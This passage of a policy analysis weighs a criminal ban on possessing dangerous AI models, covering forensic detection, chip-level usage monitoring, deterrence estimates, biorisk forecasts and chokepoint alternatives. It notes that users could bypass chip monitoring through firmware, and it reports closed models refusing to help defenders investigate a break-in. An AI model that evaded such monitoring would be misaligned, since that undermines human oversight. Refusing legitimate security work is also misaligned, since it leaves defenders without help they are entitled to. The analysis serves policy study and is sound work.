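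Records of hardware purchases would be little help in finding people who run small models, because those people buy the same graphics cards as gamers. A register of buyers would intrude on millions of gamers and still miss everyone who already owned a card. The records would be more useful for the largest models. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3 (Commey, 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*), and few private individuals buy that many.

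Informants can reveal things that no log records, such as a plan someone discussed with a friend. They are more useful against companies, where many colleagues might notice a banned model, than against someone working alone at home. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), that relying on whistleblowers, audits and investigations takes more resources and gives a less complete picture. Encouraging tips would also encourage false accusations, and would mean asking people to watch their relatives and colleagues.

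A seized computer gives by far the best evidence. Murtuza (2026), in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, examined three popular programs for running models at home and recovered logs of which models the user had run, along with readable histories of the user's requests. One program, llama.cpp, has no standard location for its files, which makes them harder to find. Murtuza assumed the suspect had not encrypted the disk or shredded files, but a careful criminal would do both. The histories can also contain medical, financial and personal details unrelated to the investigation.

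Police need a reason to seize a computer. If they examined the computers of one adult in 1,000 each year, a typical user of a banned model would face a 0.1% chance of discovery in a year and about a 1% chance over ten years. Someone who did nothing else suspicious would face a lower risk.

### Chips that report what they run

Researchers have proposed making the chips report how people use them. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, already has counters for calculations, memory use and power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers adapting these counters the cheapest approach but the weakest against cheating, because Nvidia designed them for debugging and a user can reach them through the chip's firmware. A count of calculations also wouldn't show which model was running.

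*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* discusses chips that would confirm which model they were running and either run only approved models or refuse to run banned ones. It leans towards a list of approved models, because it is hard to prove that any other model lacks a dangerous ability. Under such a list, hobbyists would need official approval for every altered copy they wanted to try on a home computer. The method also works only on chips that someone is monitoring.

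The proposals generally don't cover home computers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests exempting gaming cards to protect privacy, and warns that many of its methods would no longer be enough if people could train dangerous models on consumer devices. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that if a model can run on consumer hardware, an authority probably couldn't control all such hardware. *The Closing Window* (2026) says that people could find ways to subvert monitoring even in data centres, and that governments that distrusted the monitoring might have to switch the chips off and let rival inspectors check.

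The closest thing to such a law is the US Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify where advanced chips are, but not what they run. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that a House committee approved the bill in March 2026. Senators planned in July to add it to the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks' office. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says the bill would also have officials study other features, such as limits on a chip's functions, but that supporters intend the bill only for data-centre chips.

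Even this limited bill is controversial. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* supports the bill and says its text rules out kill switches. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares it to the Clipper chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the Clinton administration promoted. A researcher found a major flaw in that chip in 1994. A law that made every gaming card report what software its owner runs would meet far more resistance.

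### How different misusers would respond

A ban makes a model harder to get and riskier to keep, so it should have the most effect on people with little skill, money or patience. Zhang classifies attackers by technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and how long they are prepared to work. Casual users, such as teenagers curious about hacking and people who make fake nude pictures of acquaintances, have little of any of these. Warnings deterred about a third of the men who would otherwise have clicked through to pornography that looked illegal. A ban might well deter a similar share of casual users, at least until they noticed that nobody was being arrested.

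Most companies would delete a banned model on their lawyers' advice. But corporate misuse is probably more often careless than malicious, and a company that uses AI carelessly can do much the same harm with a permitted model.

Professional criminals already accept the risk of prison for fraud or extortion, and the arrest of about 2% of Blackshades buyers didn't end demand for that kind of software. They also have other models to choose from. Commey reports that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated the cost of one long test of hacking ability, at advertised prices, as about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheapest model may be less capable, but a gang that lost its preferred model could still afford to use another.

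People planning mass harm are the least likely to fear an additional charge, especially if they expect to die in the attack. Laura Dugan, Gary LaFree and Alex Piquero found that measures such as metal detectors significantly reduced only non-terrorist hijackings. A possession offence might still lead some planners to avoid a banned model because getting it could attract attention. But if the ban covered only that model, they might find another that was nearly as good. When OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in 2025, it scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on practical biology questions, according to Zhang, and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well.

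Foreign intelligence services would ignore the ban. They can run models where no other country's police can search, and some can train their own or steal others.

### A formula and two examples

The share of harm that a ban prevents can be written as

share prevented = the sum, over all groups, of h × g × n

Here h is the group's share of the expected harm from the banned model, g is the share of the group that gives up the model, and n is the share of those people's harm that they don't replace by using a substitute. If casual users cause 60% of the harm, half of them give up the model, and those who give it up don't replace 60% of their harm, the ban's effect on this group prevents 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 18% of all the harm. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a similar approach, breaking an attack into stages with six parameters.

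All the numbers in the next table are assumptions. In the "spread" example, most of the harm comes from many casual users, as it might with an image model. In the "concentrated" example, most of it comes from a few people planning mass harm, as it might with a model that could help make a biological weapon. Each group responds to the ban the same way in both examples.

| Group | Share of harm, spread | Share of harm, concentrated | Give up the model if only supply is banned | Give up if possession is also a crime | Harm that doesn't return through substitutes |
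|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual users | 60% | 5% | 35% | 50% | 60% |
| Companies | 10% | 2% | 80% | 90% | 50% |
| Profit-seeking criminals | 25% | 13% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| People planning mass harm | 4% | 60% | 3% | 5% | 50% |
| Foreign states | 1% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The formula then gives these results for a ban on both supply and possession:

| Share of all harm prevented | Spread | Concentrated |
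|---|---|---|
| Through casual users | 18.0% | 1.5% |
| Through companies | 4.5% | 0.9% |
| Through profit-seeking criminals | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Through people planning mass harm | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Through foreign states | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 23.1% | 4.2% |
| Part that the possession offence adds | 6.2% | 1.3% |

The ban prevents more than five times as much of the harm in the spread example, even though people behave the same way in both examples, so the result depends most on who causes the harm. Within the spread example, casual users affect the total most. If ten percentage points more of them gave up the model, the ban would prevent another 3.6% of the harm. If most of those who gave it up found good substitutes, so that only 20% of their harm was prevented, the total would fall from 23% to 11%.

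In the concentrated example, deterring another ten percentage points of the casual users would prevent only another 0.3% of the harm. Deterring another ten points of the people planning mass harm would prevent another 3%, but nothing in the research on deterrence suggests how a possession offence could do that.

The formula probably overstates how much harm the ban would prevent. It assumes that the people who give up the model would have caused as much harm as others in their group, but the most dangerous members are probably the least likely to give it up. It also doesn't account for deterrence fading over time. If the fear of arrest lasted six months, as it did among Swedish file sharers, the possession offence would prevent an average of about 1.5% of the harm over two years in the spread example, not 6.2%.

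A small percentage can still matter if the harm is enormous. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity on the annual chance in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That increase of 0.95 percentage points amounts to at least 950 expected deaths a year.

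In the examples, the possession offence prevents 1% of the harm from people planning mass harm, because it raises the share of them who give up the model by two percentage points, and half of the harm those people would have caused never happens. If all of the extra epidemic risk came from people running banned models, and every country passed the same ban, the offence would save about ten lives a year on average.

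That estimate rests on very uncertain forecasts. Most participants thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. However, Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk after seeing the results of a randomised trial of how much AI helped people with laboratory work.

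### What a possession offence could do without deterring anyone

Police could use a possession offence to arrest someone before having enough evidence of a plan. Britain's terrorism laws work partly this way. Hall explains that they exist to allow early intervention, and that one makes it a crime to possess terrorist manuals.

The Southport case shows the limits of this approach. Axel Rudakubana, who murdered three girls there in July 2024, had an al-Qaeda training manual and had made the poison ricin. Having the manual was already a crime, but police found it only when they searched his home after the attack. A possession offence lets police hold a suspect they have already found, but doesn't help them find one. Hall suggested that the government consider a new offence of planning a mass killing without a terrorist motive. It would apply whatever tools the planner used, and would not criminalise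 merely having a model.

Hall has also considered offences aimed at AI itself. *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (Hall, 2025) examines seven kinds of harm that terrorists might cause with generative AI. Computer Weekly quotes him as expecting "immense difficulties" in proving that someone had designed a model to produce terrorist content. He thought terrorists were far more likely to use powerful general models than ones designed for that purpose.

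A possession charge could also help prosecutors who can't prove a more serious one. If police found a banned model next to half-finished attack software, a court could convict the owner of possession even if the software's purpose was unclear. But request histories like those Murtuza recovered might prove the purpose, in which case existing law would often be enough. And if millions of people had the model, police could find a charge against almost anyone they disliked.

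The offence would keep cautious companies away from the model, but so would a rule that applied only to companies. The offence could also express disapproval. Curl and Rozenshtein think that punishing particular uses of AI, such as fake pornography and deceptive political advertisements, can shape what people regard as acceptable. Their examples are all harmful acts, and a law against possessing a general-purpose tool would show much less clearly what is unacceptable. Curl and Rozenshtein also warn that heavy liability could discourage journalists from testing models for bias and small businesses from using helpful software.

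### What defenders would lose

Commey weighs the benefits of withholding a powerful AI model against the costs by modeling how quickly different groups could find an adequate substitute. Commey assumes that the chance a group has found one after t years is 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the group's yearly rate of finding substitutes. The illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 13 and 17 months.

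After a year, 61% of sophisticated attackers and 50% of defenders would have a substitute, so publishing the model would help only the remaining 39% of attackers and 50% of defenders. Casual misusers would gain almost the full benefit, because they have hardly any other way to get such a model. With these values, withholding the model hinders casual misusers most and sophisticated attackers least, with defenders in between. If defenders found substitutes faster than attackers, withholding it would hinder attackers more than defenders.

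Commey then ran a fuller version of the model that also varied the benefits of open access and the harm from being unable to recall a published model. The table shows how often each policy came out best across 2,048 combinations of assumptions.

| Policy | Best in |
|---|---|
| Publish the weights with safeguards | 43.6% of combinations |
| Give defenders the model first, then publish it | 31.3% |
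| Keep the model closed | 18.3% |
| Publish the weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose for his assumptions, so they are not probabilities. Keeping the model closed won in 7.7% of combinations when he narrowed the ranges and in 32.3% when he widened them. The result also varied with the level of casual misuse, from 2.5% of combinations in the lowest quarter of the misuse range to 38.2% in the highest, which fits the spread example above.

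Commey's model concerns a laboratory deciding whether to publish an AI model. A ban on possessing one that is already public is harder to justify. By not publishing, the laboratory can keep the AI model from attackers for a while, but a government can't regain control of it after publication. A ban would take it mainly from people who obey the law, including most defenders, while attackers who already had copies could keep them.

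In the concentrated example, the possession offence prevents 1.3% of the harm from the banned model. The offence would increase harm overall if giving up the model left defenders unable to stop attacks that did more harm than that. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to investigate a break-in after closed models refused to help, but Commey notes that nobody has measured how often such refusals happen or how much difference the open model made. An exemption for security work would reduce the loss to defenders, mostly in organisations large enough to apply for one.

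### The same effort spent at chokepoints or on defences

Suppose a government hired 100 investigators to enforce a possession offence and each completed one case a month. If a million people had the banned model, they would investigate 0.12% of those people a year. The government could instead assign ten investigators to each of the ten largest hosting platforms and cloud companies, to check what they offered and to whom. That wouldn't affect copies people already had, but most casual users could no longer easily access the model.

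Curl and Rozenshtein favour this kind of approach. Because the certainty of punishment deters people far more than its severity, they suggest that investing in monitoring and detection may be more worthwhile than raising penalties. Well-publicised cases, they add, may matter more for their effect on everyone else than on the defendants. They consider chokepoints more valuable where the law can't easily reach users. Elsewhere in the guide they recommend high statutory penalties for users who misuse AI, which fits poorly with their advice on detection. High penalties make more sense for harmful acts that leave victims and evidence than for private possession, which usually leaves neither.

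*The Open-Weight Paradox* would make companies that distribute open weights commercially share legal responsibility for foreseeable harm. Curl and Rozenshtein point to a chokepoint outside AI, the marketplaces that sell chemicals and laboratory equipment. Someone making a biological weapon needs physical materials as well as advice. Similarly, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* says controls on nuclear weapons were enormously costly but at least somewhat enforceable, because the weapons need enriched uranium.

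In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the experts' median estimate of the epidemic risk fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if developers kept the most advanced models closed and protected them against attempts to bypass their safeguards, and if companies that make DNA to order had to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the measures together would remove almost 90% of the risk that AI had added. Part of that benefit comes from not publishing weights, so the survey supports controls before publication. It doesn't show that punishing possession afterwards would help.

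Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* against relying on keeping dangerous models out of people's hands. She distinguishes restricting the most advanced AI of the day from restricting a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. The most advanced models keep getting more expensive to train, so few organisations can make them, but a fixed ability keeps getting cheaper to achieve, until a model that has it can run on a good gaming computer.

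Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium each year. Inspectors could watch a few large facilities at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become more invasive and less effective. The same would happen to a possession ban on models as those with the banned abilities became able to run on laptops instead of only in data centres.

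Toner would instead use the time before an ability becomes widely available, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to prepare for it. Defenders could repair software, screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment and improve detection of disease outbreaks. She supports short delays in publishing powerful models because they lengthen the buffer, but admits it could be too short if AI advances very fast. By the AI Security Institute's estimates, the buffer for cyberattack skills has shortened since she wrote in April 2025.

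One attempt to use this time is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the White House announced in July 2026. It passes information about software flaws found with AI to people who defend government systems and critical infrastructure. According to Commey, the announcement gave no figures on how quickly those people repair the flaws.

That speed matters in Commey's model, which estimates the chance that defenders who receive an AI model early will put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the AI model becomes public. If defenders take two years on average and have a six-month head start, the chance is about 18%. Doubling the head start to a year raises it to 26%. With the original six-month head start, cutting the defenders' average time to five months raises it to about 58%.
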